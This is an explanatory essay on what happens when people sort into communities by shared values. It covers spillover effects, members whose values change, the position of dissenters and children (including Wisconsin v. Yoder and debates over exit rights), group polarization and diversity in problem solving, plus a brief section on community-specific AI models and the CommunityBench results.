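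Sorting can also separate people whose differences were useful. In Spolaore's example, a society may be better off if some people like turkey sandwiches and others like chicken, because each person can eat what they want and the society uses both foods. Differences cause trouble mainly when everyone has to share the same thing. Residents of a town have more reason to separate over laws than over tastes in music, unless they all have to pay for the same concert hall.

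### Effects on people outside

Some decisions affect people who had no part in them. In Tiebout's examples, a town that sprays its trees also protects its neighbours' trees from disease, and criminals from a poorly policed town may cross into the next one. He thought large effects of this kind could justify joint government. Communities also share resources. If Ruth's town and Ines's town take water from the same river, neither can decide alone how much each may use. Bader notes that Nozick's argument about utopia includes no account of who owns what, which the state needs before it can stop communities from seizing each other's property.

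The communities then need an aggregation rule for their joint decisions, and sorting may make those decisions harder because it turns disagreements within one community into disagreements between communities. Before the split in the example, a vote among all 100 people would have chosen A by 60 to 40. If each new community sends one delegate to represent its majority, one delegate will want A and the other B, and they will be deadlocked.

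Many values are also about other people's lives. Daniel wants nobody to sleep outdoors, and he will still want that if he moves to a generous town with a night shelter and Ruth's town closes its only one. Sorting suits Ines better, because she mainly wants somewhere to hear music. How much sorting can achieve depends on how many people have values like hers.

### Members who change their minds

Communities sorted by values become less well sorted as those values change. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the 100 people switch between A and B after the split, at the same rate in every group, and nobody moves. The number of people the two communities satisfy then falls from 85 to 85 − 70*f*, because some of those 85 no longer want what their community chose and some of the other 15 now do. A single community that chose A would satisfy 60 − 20*f*.

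| Share who switch | Satisfied in two communities | Satisfied in one community |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 60 |
| 10% | 78 | 58 |
| 20% | 71 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |

The advantage of sorting shrinks steadily as people switch, and disappears if half of them do. They could move again to restore it, but each move is disruptive, and by then Tom may have a job nearby and children at the local school.

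If people instead take on the values of those around them, communities could become more uniform and their members more satisfied over time. Members would approve of a community partly because it had changed them, as with Aneri's police self. Bader points out that Nozick's definition of utopia doesn't rule this out. A community would count as a utopia even if its leaders had brainwashed every unhappy member into loving it, because the definition depends only on whether people's present preferences match their community.

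Nozick also allowed people to temporarily sign away their right to leave. If Tom at 24 agreed to stay in Ines's town for thirty years, Nozick's theory of rights would let the town hold him to it even after he became religious. Bader observes that this conflicts with the argument for utopia, because Tom would no longer be in the community he thinks best. The town may have good reason to want such promises, since it can't easily pay for a concert hall if half its taxpayers may leave. But the promise would let Tom at 24 decide where he must live after his values change.

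Borders can outlast the disagreement that produced them. Spolaore gives the example of the Low Countries, where the division between Protestants and Catholics helped determine the borders but later became less important than the division between Dutch and French speakers. If people sort into communities by their main disagreement today, those communities may be internally divided over whatever disagreement becomes most important later.

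### Communities with their own AI models

AI avoids some of these problems. Ruth doesn't have to sell her house to use an assistant that shares her outlook, and if her views change, she can switch assistants the same day. She can also belong to several communities at once, perhaps asking her congregation's assistant about grief and a choir's assistant about music, so it matters less that people who agree on one question disagree on others. Separate assistants don't help with a shared building such as the schoolhouse.

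Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that communities should have more control because a few companies now decide which views their models repeat and which they suppress. They propose that developers say whom a model is for and how those people will use it, leave room for conflicting views, and give people real influence over the result. They say most projects so far have only consulted the public. For example, Anthropic's later models adopted only one of the principles from its 2023 public vote.

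Peter and Devlin allow for disagreement about values within a community. They think cultures develop through argument among their members, and that a model should keep this disagreement visible. They also accept that decentralising AI can't replace wider social change. Communities can already adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, although this takes skills and money that a small congregation may not have.

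It is also unclear how well models can learn what a particular community prefers. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 6,919 communities from the discussion site Reddit. In one task, a model read a community's profile and a question, then had to pick the reply that the community liked best. There were four replies on average, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time.

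The models were often much better at recognising a community from its votes than at predicting which reply it would like best. GPT-4o identified the right community 84 per cent of the time but picked its favourite reply only 39 per cent of the time. The subject of a discussion may indicate which forum it came from without showing what the members care about.

These results probably understate what AI can do now, since all 17 models date from 2024 or 2025. Upvotes are a rough measure of values, because a reply may get them for being funny or early. Lin and Wei had to estimate how many people voted each way, because Reddit publishes only the difference. Giving the models more of a community's past conversations improved their answers.

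Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. This resembles the trade-off in Alesina and Spolaore's model, with data in place of tax revenue. A narrower community may agree on more, but it produces less text from which a model could learn what its members want. Lin and Wei suggest combining communities to describe individuals. A small model they trained on the Reddit data predicted people's answers to social surveys better than a model given only their demographic details.

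A small congregation's assistant might have too little data about its members and have to rely on what it had learned about Christians in general, so it would miss whatever made that congregation different. More data would help with this, but not with disagreement inside the congregation. If the assistant always gave the answer most members preferred, it would give that answer even to members who disagreed with it.

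## Minorities and dissenters in small, homogeneous communities

When the 100 people in the earlier example split into two communities, 85 of them got the option they wanted. The other 15 became *internal minorities*, people inside a community who dissent from its dominant values or lose out because of them. They are outvoted and have to live among people who mostly disagree with them.

| | Others who disagree, before the split | Others who disagree, after the split |
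|---|---|---|
| 50 A supporters in the first community | 40 of 99 (40%) | 5 of 54 (9%) |
| 5 B supporters in the first community | 60 of 99 (61%) | 50 of 54 (93%) |
| 35 B supporters in the second community | 60 of 99 (61%) | 10 of 44 (23%) |
| 10 A supporters in the second community | 40 of 99 (40%) | 35 of 44 (80%) |

A supporter of B in the first community used to have 39 allies and now has four. Before the split, B would have won if 11 of the 60 A supporters had changed sides. In the first community, 23 of the 50 A supporters would now have to change sides for B to win. The majority there can ignore the minority with little risk of losing.

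### Madison's argument for large republics

The French philosopher Montesquieu had held that a republic must be small. James Madison, later a US president, argued the reverse in *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787 in support of the proposed US constitution. He was worried about *factions*, groups whose shared passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or with the good of the whole community. Voters can defeat a faction that is in the minority, but a majority faction can use the government for its own ends. Madison's reasons for thinking this more likely in a small society were roughly as follows:

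1. A smaller society contains fewer distinct parties and interests.
2. When there are fewer of them, one is more often a majority.
3. A majority of fewer people, living closer together, can more easily agree on a plan and carry it out.
4. Morality and religion do not reliably restrain a majority that has both the motive and the opportunity to oppress others.
5. So minorities are in more danger in a small society.

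Madison also considered preventing factions by giving all citizens the same opinions. He thought this impossible as long as people are free to reason and sometimes reason badly. Sorting instead brings together people who already agree, but it never does so perfectly. On Madison's reasoning, the people who don't fit would be safer in a mixed society.

Chance alone will sometimes give one group a majority in a very small society. If 30 per cent of a country's people belong to one sect, that sect would have a majority in about 16 per cent of randomly chosen groups of five, but in fewer than one in 10,000 groups of 101. It would almost never have a majority by chance in a town of several thousand. But people don't choose their towns at random, and they create such majorities when they deliberately sort themselves by values.

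### Pressure without laws

Madison was mainly concerned with what governments do, but small groups can also enforce conformity without passing laws, as the political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte described in *Size and Democracy* (1973). Anckar's *Homogeneity and Smallness* (1999) quotes their summary of a widely held view that in a small, homogeneous system, more people follow a single code and everyone learns it by example. On this view, "violations are visible" and easy to punish, whether openly or subtly.

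Suppose Daniel moves to a small town where everyone goes to church, and he stays home on Sundays. Nobody would notice in a city, but here his landlord does, and so does the only plumber, who is married to the head of the school. All of them could make his life difficult without breaking the law.

Crooked Timber's blog post *Thinking About Groups* (2017) imagines an extreme case in which an association of white residents shuns one family, along with any white person who refuses to join in. Each member is only using the freedom to choose whom to associate with, but together they could maintain something close to apartheid. The family might also have no practical way to escape.

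### How shifting coalitions protect minorities

Variety can stop a hostile majority from forming, as Madison argued. It can also give groups a reason to treat each other well. Suppose 40 of a town's 100 residents support Ruth, 35 support Daniel and 25 support Ines. No group has a majority, but any two together do. Ruth's and Ines's supporters might vote together for a choir school, Ruth's and Daniel's for a soup kitchen, and Daniel's and Ines's against a tax exemption for churches. Each group sometimes loses, but it may later need the votes of people it now opposes, so it is unwise to treat them badly.

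The losing group can also break up a winning coalition by offering one of its members a better deal. A similar instability made the committee's votes cycle. That was a problem when the committee wanted a consistent ranking, but here the instability keeps anyone from winning permanently.

If Ruth's supporters grow to 60, they can win every vote without bargaining with anyone else. Coalitions also stop shifting if one division determines people's views on everything else. Suppose the town votes on ten questions, and 60 per cent of residents are on the winning side each time. If people's views on one question are unrelated to their views on the others, a resident has about a one in 10,000 chance of losing all ten votes, but if the same 60 people win every time, the other 40 lose all ten.

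Sorting can produce the second situation, especially if people sort by something like religion, which affects their views on schools, shops, marriage and much else. The five B supporters in the first community can hope for allies only on questions that have little to do with A and B.

Even in a varied society, shifting coalitions do little for people nobody wants as allies. If all three groups find Joseph's views offensive, each can ignore him without losing an ally. The people who sleep outdoors may have too few votes to be worth bargaining with.

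### Evidence from small states and towns

Anckar tested whether small societies are less varied by comparing the 43 independent states that had fewer than a million people with four groups of larger countries. He measured ethnic and religious diversity on an index where 0 means complete uniformity. Size made little difference to diversity. Tonga scored 0.02 for ethnic diversity, but Djibouti, another microstate, scored 0.81. Bangladesh, one of the world's most populous countries, scored 0.05.

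The microstates did have far fewer political parties, which Anckar used as a rough measure of how much people's attitudes differ. The electoral system did not explain the gap:

| Average number of parties | Microstates | States with over 20 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality or majority voting | 5.1 | 27.0 |
| Proportional or mixed voting | 8.1 | 26.2 |

Anckar's explanation is that people in small places, particularly islands, know each other and have to get along. Among microstates with fewer than 500,000 people, islands averaged 4.1 parties and the others 7.3. But dissenters may also keep quiet because everyone knows who they are, as Dahl and Tufte's account would suggest. Party counts can't distinguish between these explanations. A small population also has fewer people to start parties. Because the count gives a tiny party as much weight as a governing one, it doesn't show how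 often one party has a majority. Anckar mentions his earlier study of small island states, which linked small size to one-party dominance, but only below a certain size.

Evidence on local government is also inconclusive. Several studies have found that local democracy seems to work better in smaller municipalities, while research on elections suggests that larger electorates have more real competition. Both could be true, since a small town may suit most residents very well but leave a few with no chance of ever winning. An average across residents would barely reflect those few.

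Madison's claim about variety therefore seems right for organised opposition but not for ethnicity or religion. None of these studies measured how often majorities mistreat minorities, so his conclusion has less support than he implied. Whatever is true of Tonga, communities formed by sorting are a special case because the purpose of sorting is to reduce the variety that Madison relied on.

### When the larger majority is the threat

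Making a society larger helps only if it adds variety. The original 100 people were divided 60 to 40 on a single question, and B supporters would be no safer among a million people divided the same way. Reuniting the two communities would undo the split's gains as well as its losses, and the five B supporters in the first community would still lose.

A large state can also overpower a group that forms a majority in its own region. Kymlicka identifies three ways to do this without violating anyone's individual civil or political rights in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998). The state can encourage outsiders to settle in the region, redraw the region's boundaries or reduce its government's powers, and adopt language policies that disadvantage the group. For example, if the county merged Ruth's town with two larger secular towns, every resident would still have one vote, but Ruth's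 neighbours might never again win a vote that mattered to them.

Madison praised the proposed constitution for leaving local matters to the states and giving matters of common concern to the national government. But people who disagree about values often disagree about which matters are local. Ruth might think her town alone should decide what its children are taught, while Daniel might think every child's education concerns the whole country.

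### Is freedom to leave enough?

When people sort into separate communities, dissenters can move to another one, a remedy that a single society can't offer. *Exit* means leaving a community whose rules one rejects, however hard leaving is. In his 2003 book *The Liberal Archipelago*, Chandran Kukathas argued that the freedom to exit is all the protection that individuals are owed. He pictured society as a group of islands whose communities tolerate each other and answer to no supreme authority. This arrangement resembles a modus vivendi between communities.

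Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, set out Kukathas's reasoning. He argues that people care most about not having to live in ways their conscience can't accept. Some communities sincerely reject equality or personal autonomy, so imposing liberal rules on them would force their members to live against their consciences. If nobody may keep a person in a community by force, anyone who cannot accept its rules can leave. He concludes that outsiders have no right to interfere with those who stay. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, quotes Kukathas as calling the right to leave "the individual's only fundamental right".

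Kukathas does not think people have to examine their lives to be free. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) describes Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan. The fisherman knows little of the world beyond his village, but he has friends, a family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. He may be better off if nobody challenges his beliefs. Another of Kukathas's examples is Fatima, a wife and mother who accepts her role in her village. He counts her as free even if she doesn't know that she could leave.

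Baccarini and Perhat reply by changing the example. Meliha has as few choices as Fatima, but she is miserable and thinks her community's values are outrageous. In one version, she stays because she has never heard that people live differently elsewhere. In another, she knows about other communities, but she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived she would not know how to support herself. Nobody forces her to stay in either version. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that freedom to leave requires information, skills and at least one decent place to go.

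Kukathas replies that an employer who raises someone's wages makes it more expensive for them to leave the job, but does nothing wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's alternatives are terrible because of her community's deliberate policies. This seems right, because the community makes leaving worse for Meliha by keeping her ignorant, while a pay rise only makes staying better.

Others doubt that the people who most need to leave are able to. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin agreed with Kukathas that the right of exit must override any right of the group, but in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) she argued that leaving must be a realistic option. Women often have the strongest reasons to leave a traditional community and the least chance to, because many received less schooling, married young and grew up expecting to obey. Fagan similarly distinguishes having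 a right of exit from being able to use it. People judge their lives by ideas they learned from their community, so a community can make it hard even to consider leaving.

Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, questioned whether staying in a community shows consent. People who leave a religion or a culture can lose their families and their sense of who they are, so those who stay have not necessarily accepted how the community treats them.

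Many people want to change their community rather than leave it. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that women in cultural minorities often cannot leave or do not want to, and that state intervention often fails them too. She thinks theorists have treated leaving and state intervention as the only options because they overlooked the state's own part in making these women vulnerable.

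The threat of dissenters leaving may push a community to reform, but only if the majority wants them to stay. Otherwise, departures can make things worse for the dissenters who remain. If two of the five B supporters left the first community, each of the remaining three would disagree with 50 of their 52 neighbours.

Kukathas admitted that his view would allow practices such as female genital mutilation and would leave vulnerable people, especially children, "at the mercy of their groups". He accepted these harms because he thought it worse to let a state decide what is morally right for people with different ethical standards. His fear of such a state is reasonable, but Meliha also has good reason to fear her community, and she has much less power to resist.

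### Children, and adults who change their minds

Children don't choose their community, and few can leave it. The US Supreme Court considered their position in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Three Amish parents took their children out at 14 or 15, after the eighth grade, because they believed high school would endanger the family's salvation. High school taught competition and worldly success, while the Amish valued humility, manual work and separation from the world. A county court fined each parent $5, but the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not compel them to keep their children in school until 16.

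Wisconsin had argued that some of the children would leave the Amish and be poorly prepared for life outside. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, called this "highly speculative". He saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and no reason to think that hard-working people with farming skills would become a burden on anyone.

Justice Byron White agreed with the result but took the worry more seriously. He wrote that some of these children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that there was evidence that many left the faith when they came of age. He thought the state had a legitimate interest in preparing them for a life they might choose later. He called the case close but sided with the parents because the children had already had eight years of school.

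Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, cited a church in Pennsylvania that had lost 30 per cent of its members, and reports of losses of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. He thought the courts should have asked the children what they wanted. Of the children, only 15-year-old Frieda Yoder had testified, and she shared her parents' beliefs.

Burger judged Amish education largely by how well it prepared people for Amish life, and by that standard it did very well. But the success of those who stayed is weak evidence about the children White and Douglas were worried about. A low rate of leaving would not have been entirely reassuring either, since people with less schooling may stay because they can't see how to earn a living elsewhere.

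Either result would have interfered with how the children formed their values. Burger thought that two more years of compulsory school would let the state influence, and perhaps determine, their religious future. Douglas thought the exemption imposed the parents' religion on them.

The court also had to judge which ways of life deserved an exemption. Burger wrote that the writer Henry David Thoreau would not have qualified, because his reasons for withdrawing to Walden Pond were philosophical rather than religious. Burger also stressed that the Amish obeyed the law and supported themselves. Douglas objected to both points. Under Burger's test, Ruth's congregation might win an exemption from the school law, but a colony of musicians led by Ines could not, even if music mattered to them as much as God does to Ruth.

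Adults who change their minds are in a different position from children. Amish people choose baptism in late adolescence and promise to follow the church's rules. Someone who made that promise at 18 might lose their faith at 34, when almost everyone they love may belong to the church. They chose to join, but with an eighth-grade education and before they had the values they now hold.

Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, separates people who leave a group because their beliefs have changed from those who leave because the group has wronged them. Her two main examples come from the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect. Franky left in his late teens after he stopped believing in the leader's teachings, and he lost most of his family ties. Teresa was 17 and had a baby, apparently by a relative twice her age. Ben-Porath thinks the state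 must enforce the law to protect Teresa, whatever the sect believes, but she does not think Franky's change of mind entitles the state to interfere with how the sect raises its children.

She argues that Franky instead needs *entrance paths* into the wider society, such as adult education and help with housing, health care and work, similar to the support some immigrants receive. After the Yoder decision, for example, Wisconsin could have set up a fund to educate adults who had left school early, including former Amish.

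### Protections and the values behind them

Each way of protecting minorities within a community depends on a value that people in different communities would have to share, or that somebody would have to impose on them.

| Protection | What it does | Value it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rights | Forbid violence, forced marriage and holding people captive | Some harms are wrong whatever a community believes | Cannot stop neighbours from shunning someone |
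| Education | Tells children about other ways of life and gives them skills to earn a living | People should be able to question and revise their values | Can weaken communities that depend on unquestioning faith |
| Appeal to a larger government | Lets dissenters take a complaint outside their community | Every member deserves an equal hearing, and outsiders may sometimes overrule the community | Gives power to a larger majority |
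| Portable resources | Give people who leave money, training or a share of common property | Freedom to leave is worth paying for | Do little for people who want to stay |

Basic rights need the least agreement. Baccarini and Perhat argue that nearly every culture recognises pain, hunger and loss of liberty as harms, which is why people everywhere have used them as punishments. But people can agree that pain is bad without agreeing that nobody may inflict it. A community that practises ritual scarring may know that it hurts and still think it is worth the pain.

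An appeal court has to decide which minority to protect. In Wisconsin v. Yoder, the Supreme Court protected Amish parents from the majority in Wisconsin, while Justice Douglas wanted it also to consider protecting Amish children from their parents. The parents were a minority in the state but had the power at home, so a rule to side with the minority would not have settled the case.

Portable resources raise the question of who should pay for them. The Hutterites, another Christian group that lives apart, own their property in common, so people who leave may have no savings. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev proposed that each community set aside a few thousand dollars for every member who leaves. Ben-Porath thinks the public should pay instead, because the wider society values free choice and gains a member, while the Hutterites lose one and may not value free choice. A public fund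 would also give the community less reason to resent the person leaving. But Hutterites who pay taxes would still have to support something that may threaten their way of life.

Education is the hardest protection to replace. Ben-Porath opposes using schools to teach children that they should consider leaving, and would rather help adults who have decided to go. That works for Franky, who managed to leave by himself, but it doesn't help Meliha until she learns that other places exist.

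Even Kukathas's archipelago needs one shared value, the freedom to leave, because somebody has to act if a community traps its members. Most of his critics also want members to have enough knowledge and money to leave. This is modest compared with imposing a whole liberal way of life, but for some communities it would still be a serious intrusion. Joseph might tolerate a fund for people who leave his town, as long as he didn't have to contribute. He would probably fight any attempt to tell the town's children about it, and they are unlikely to use it if they never hear of it.

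## How homogeneity affects learning and changes of mind

A like-minded community most obviously harms dissenters, but it may also harm members who fit in. They may judge facts less well, become more extreme in their opinions, or know of fewer alternatives when they reconsider their values. A community can have any one of these problems without the others. For example, Ruth's congregation might be excellent at predicting floods while its children grow up without meeting anyone who lives differently.

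### Majorities as judges of fact

Condorcet's *jury theorem* is about a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The majority's chance of being right then rises with each pair of voters added, and approaches certainty as the group grows.

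Suppose the town needs to know whether the schoolhouse roof will last another ten winters, and each resident has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority vote among three residents is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so its chance of being right is about 65 per cent. With 101 voters, the chance is 98 per cent.

Real voters are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even a secret ballot doesn't make them independent. Secrecy stops them from copying each other's votes, but they may still have read the same evidence or learned to think about the problem in the same way.

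Suppose all the residents rely on one surveyor's report. Four times out of five the report is sound, and each resident then has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Otherwise it is misleading, and each has only a 20 per cent chance. On average, a resident is still right 60 per cent of the time, but large majorities do much worse than before:

| Voters | Independent | All rely on one report | All repeat one person's opinion |
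|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 60% |

A majority that relies on the report can't be right much more than 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote, because extra voters make the wrong answer more likely to win when the report is misleading.

This suggests that splitting a society into smaller towns by itself reduces accuracy only slightly, because 101 independent voters already do almost as well as a million. But people who share values may also share sources. If everyone in Ruth's town gets their news from the church newsletter, one careless article could mislead them all. A town with mixed values and a single newspaper has the same problem, and a town of churchgoers who read widely may avoid it.

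### Do diverse groups solve problems better?

People can also differ in how they look for an answer. Hong and Page (2004) reported that a team chosen at random can beat a team of the best individuals. Their explanation, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, was that the best individuals tend to be alike.

Their evidence came mainly from a simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). In the simulation, a problem is a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points are better answers. Each problem solver has a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 4, 12, 5 checks the point four ahead and moves there if it is higher. From its current point, it does the same with 12, then 5, and repeats the list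 until none of the three numbers leads to a higher point. In a team, each member starts where the previous one got stuck, and the team stops when no member can find a higher point.

Grim and colleagues compared a team of the nine solvers who had the best individual scores to a team of nine random solvers on 1,000 different loops. The best solvers reached an average height of 92.53 and the random ones 94.82. The random team did better 97.6 per cent of the time, although its average lead was only about 2 per cent. On one loop, all nine of the best solvers had both 4 and 12 in their lists, so they had few ways to help each other when they got stuck.

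Hong and Page also published a theorem, and Page later wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2". The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, replied that the theorem was incorrect as stated, and trivial once corrected. It needed a further assumption that no two answers are equally good. With that added, its assumptions imply that:

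- no solver working alone always finds the best answer;
- all the solvers working together always find it;
- extra copies of the same solver add nothing.

Suppose there are six kinds of solver. Fifty solvers picked at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, so they will find the best answer. But the best fifty out of 10,000 will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind, and they will sometimes fail to find it. The theorem therefore compares all the kinds working together with one solver working alone. Thompson pointed out that this can't tell us whom to hire, because job applicants aren't identical copies of one another.

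She also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random team. She noted that one could call the same measure "hostility" and conclude that teams should hire people who dislike each other, to show how much the original conclusion depended on the word "diversity".

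Her critics accept some of this. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects her mathematical objections but values her discussion of randomness. Grim and colleagues say that the missing assumption is easy to add and that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also takes the success of such teams as support for the original interpretation.

Grim and colleagues found a different weakness. The heights are random, so doing well on one loop gives a solver no advantage on the next, and the "best" solvers are just lucky. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar heights, some solvers did well on one problem after another, as real experts do. Teams of these experts usually beat more diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reaches what seems the fairest conclusion, that diversity may sometimes beat ability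 but Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

Even a stronger result would be weak evidence about communities that sort by values, because people who share values can still think in different ways. Ines's town of music lovers might include a plumber, an accountant and a nurse, who would each look for the cause of a leak differently.

### Questions without a correct answer

Both results assume that some answers are better than others whatever the group decides. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the theorems' "main metaphysical assumption". Hong and Page's solvers also agree about which points are higher. Ruth, Daniel and Ines could search the same loop together, but each would rate different points highest.

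If subjectivism is true, these results apply only to the factual part of a decision. The town can be right or wrong about how many people sleep outdoors in January or what a new roof costs. It can also be right or wrong about people's attitudes, such as whether most residents would be glad of a concert hall in ten years, even if there is no correct answer to whether music matters more than worship.

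If subjectivism is false, the jury theorem could apply to values as well. But a shared upbringing might then mislead people about what matters, just as the surveyor's report did about the roof. If everyone in a town had learned their values from the same three teachers, even near-unanimous agreement would give them little reason for confidence in those values.

A few models let people judge answers by different standards. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* reports that, under certain conditions, scientists with different standards can reach more satisfying results than scientists who share the same standards. This is closer to the town's problem, except that one theory can meet different standards by being both simple and accurate, and the town can't make the schoolhouse both a chapel and a shelter.

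### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

People who lean the same way on a question often hold more extreme views after discussing it with each other. Sunstein (2000) called this *group polarization*, a "striking but largely neglected" regularity.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) tested how discussion among like-minded people changes their opinions. The 63 participants came from two cities in Colorado: Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. In groups drawn from a single city, they discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme, and opinions within each group became more alike.

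Discussion therefore reduced diversity of opinion within each community and increased it between communities, as sorting a population does. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues treat these as separate effects. A group *homogenizes* if its members' opinions become less spread out, and it *polarizes* if their average moves towards the nearer extreme. A group could do either without the other. For example, if Ines's friends all settled on their original average view, they would homogenize without polarizing.

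One common explanation for polarization is that people want to be seen as good members of their group. Another is that they mostly hear arguments for one side. Suppose five of Ines's friends each know three arguments for a concert hall and one against it, and that no two of them know the same argument. Each starts with two more arguments for the hall than against it. After they talk, everyone knows 15 for and 5 against, a difference of ten. If five of Daniel's friends joined them, each with one argument for the hall and three against, everyone would end up with 20 on each side.

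It makes sense for Ines's friends to become more confident after hearing more good arguments. They go wrong only if they forget that people moved to their town because they already knew arguments for music, so the arguments they hear there are not a fair sample.

The Colorado study was small, and it can't show how the same people would have changed in politically mixed groups. It also doesn't separate changes in values from changes in beliefs. A conservative who became more opposed to action on global warming may have come to care more about economic freedom, or just become surer that the action wouldn't work.

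More extreme opinions are not always worse, either. Wanting to abolish slavery outright was once extreme. In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) argues that strong differences in values can prompt people to reflect on what kind of society they want, but can also cause conflict when people feel unable to compromise. For sorted communities, these differences matter most when they have to decide something together. If Ruth's and Ines's towns both became surer of their views, they would find it harder to agree on how to share the river.

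### Deliberation that reduced division

Discussion can also bring people closer together. The political scientist James Fishkin runs *deliberative polls*, in which a representative sample of people discuss balanced information in small moderated groups. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one poll, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Many of the Republicans had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. In the discussions, they heard evidence that undocumented immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates.

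Sunstein noted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize. He attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive materials that present competing claims about facts and values.

Fishkin's events differ from the Colorado experiment in at least two ways, since the participants are politically mixed and receive balanced information. It is hard to tell from these studies which matters more. If the information matters more, a like-minded town could get much of the benefit by inviting outside speakers. If people need to hear an argument from someone who believes it, the town would have to find people who disagree.

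The Republicans also seem to have changed mostly their beliefs, not their values. Balanced information helps with the part of a disagreement that rests on false beliefs. It wouldn't settle the argument between Ruth and Ines, who could agree on every fact about the schoolhouse and still disagree.

### Mill's experiments in living

The loss that matters most to someone like Tom is a shortage of alternatives. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people need to see different ways of life in practice. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

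1. People can be wrong about how to live, just as they can be wrong about facts.
2. They should therefore be free to try different ways of life, as long as they don't harm others.
3. Everyone else can see how these experiments turn out, and copy or avoid them.
4. Even a good custom may not suit a particular person, and someone who only follows custom gets no practice at choosing.

Tom, for example, suspects that he may come to care about worship because he watched his parents care about it. If he had grown up among concertgoers, he might feel at 34 that something was missing from his life without knowing what. Or he might feel that nothing was missing, because people often stop wanting what they never see.

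Mill thought that experience would reveal the worth of different ways of life. A subjectivist can use most of his argument, although it sounds like a search for correct answers. By watching churchgoers, Tom can learn what a religious life is like and whether he would care about it, even if there is no further fact about whether he should. Mill's argument is therefore more useful here than the jury theorem, which applies to a choice of values only if one of them is correct.

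People can't learn everything by watching others, because some experiences teach things that can't be learned any other way, as L. A. Paul argues about parenthood. But having neighbours who live differently also makes it easier to try another way of life. In a mixed town, Tom could go to church for a month and then stop. If the nearest church were in another town, he might have to move to find out whether he belonged there.

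### Can a subculture be more original?

One objection is that a mixed public may be bad at producing new ways of life, because people with an unusual idea have to keep defending it to neighbours who don't see the point. Ines's friends might play whatever their neighbours will put up with in a mixed town, whereas in their own town they could spend ten years developing a style that almost everyone hates at first.

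Mill would have had some sympathy with this. He feared the pressure of public opinion and regretted that people from different classes, trades and neighbourhoods, who had once lived in almost separate worlds, increasingly read and saw the same things. He also credited Europe's progress to the variety among its nations and classes. This is an argument for the kind of diversity that sorting increases, which is diversity between communities.

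Research on problem solving partly supports the objection. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reviews many models in which a group searches for a good solution to a hard problem. Groups that settle on an answer quickly often miss a better one. Anything that keeps several solutions under consideration for longer tends to improve the final result, though it also takes more time.

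One way to do this is to divide people into loosely connected groups. In one model, people combine ingredients into a potion to stop a virus, and can use each successful potion as an ingredient in the next. Populations split into small groups that met only occasionally could do better than populations where everyone saw everyone else's results. The groups found different potions, which they could combine when they met.

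*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) distinguishes between what people know and what they are good at. In its simulations, mixing people with different abilities worked best. But surrounding people with others who had similar knowledge worked better in the long run, because this preserved more variety in the population as a whole. If values work like knowledge here, a town of music lovers with different skills might be a good place for new ideas.

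The models that Smaldino and colleagues consider may not apply to values, though, because everyone in them has the same goal and agrees on which solution is better. Joseph would think Ines's town had failed if it put music before God, however happy its residents were, so he would not see it as an experiment that might turn out well.

The groups in these models also have to learn from each other eventually. Smaldino and colleagues list distrust of outsiders among the things that can preserve variety, because it makes people keep their own solutions for longer. But it also keeps them from noticing when someone else has found a better one. If every town distrusted the others, people might know only their own town's way of life, even if society contained many.

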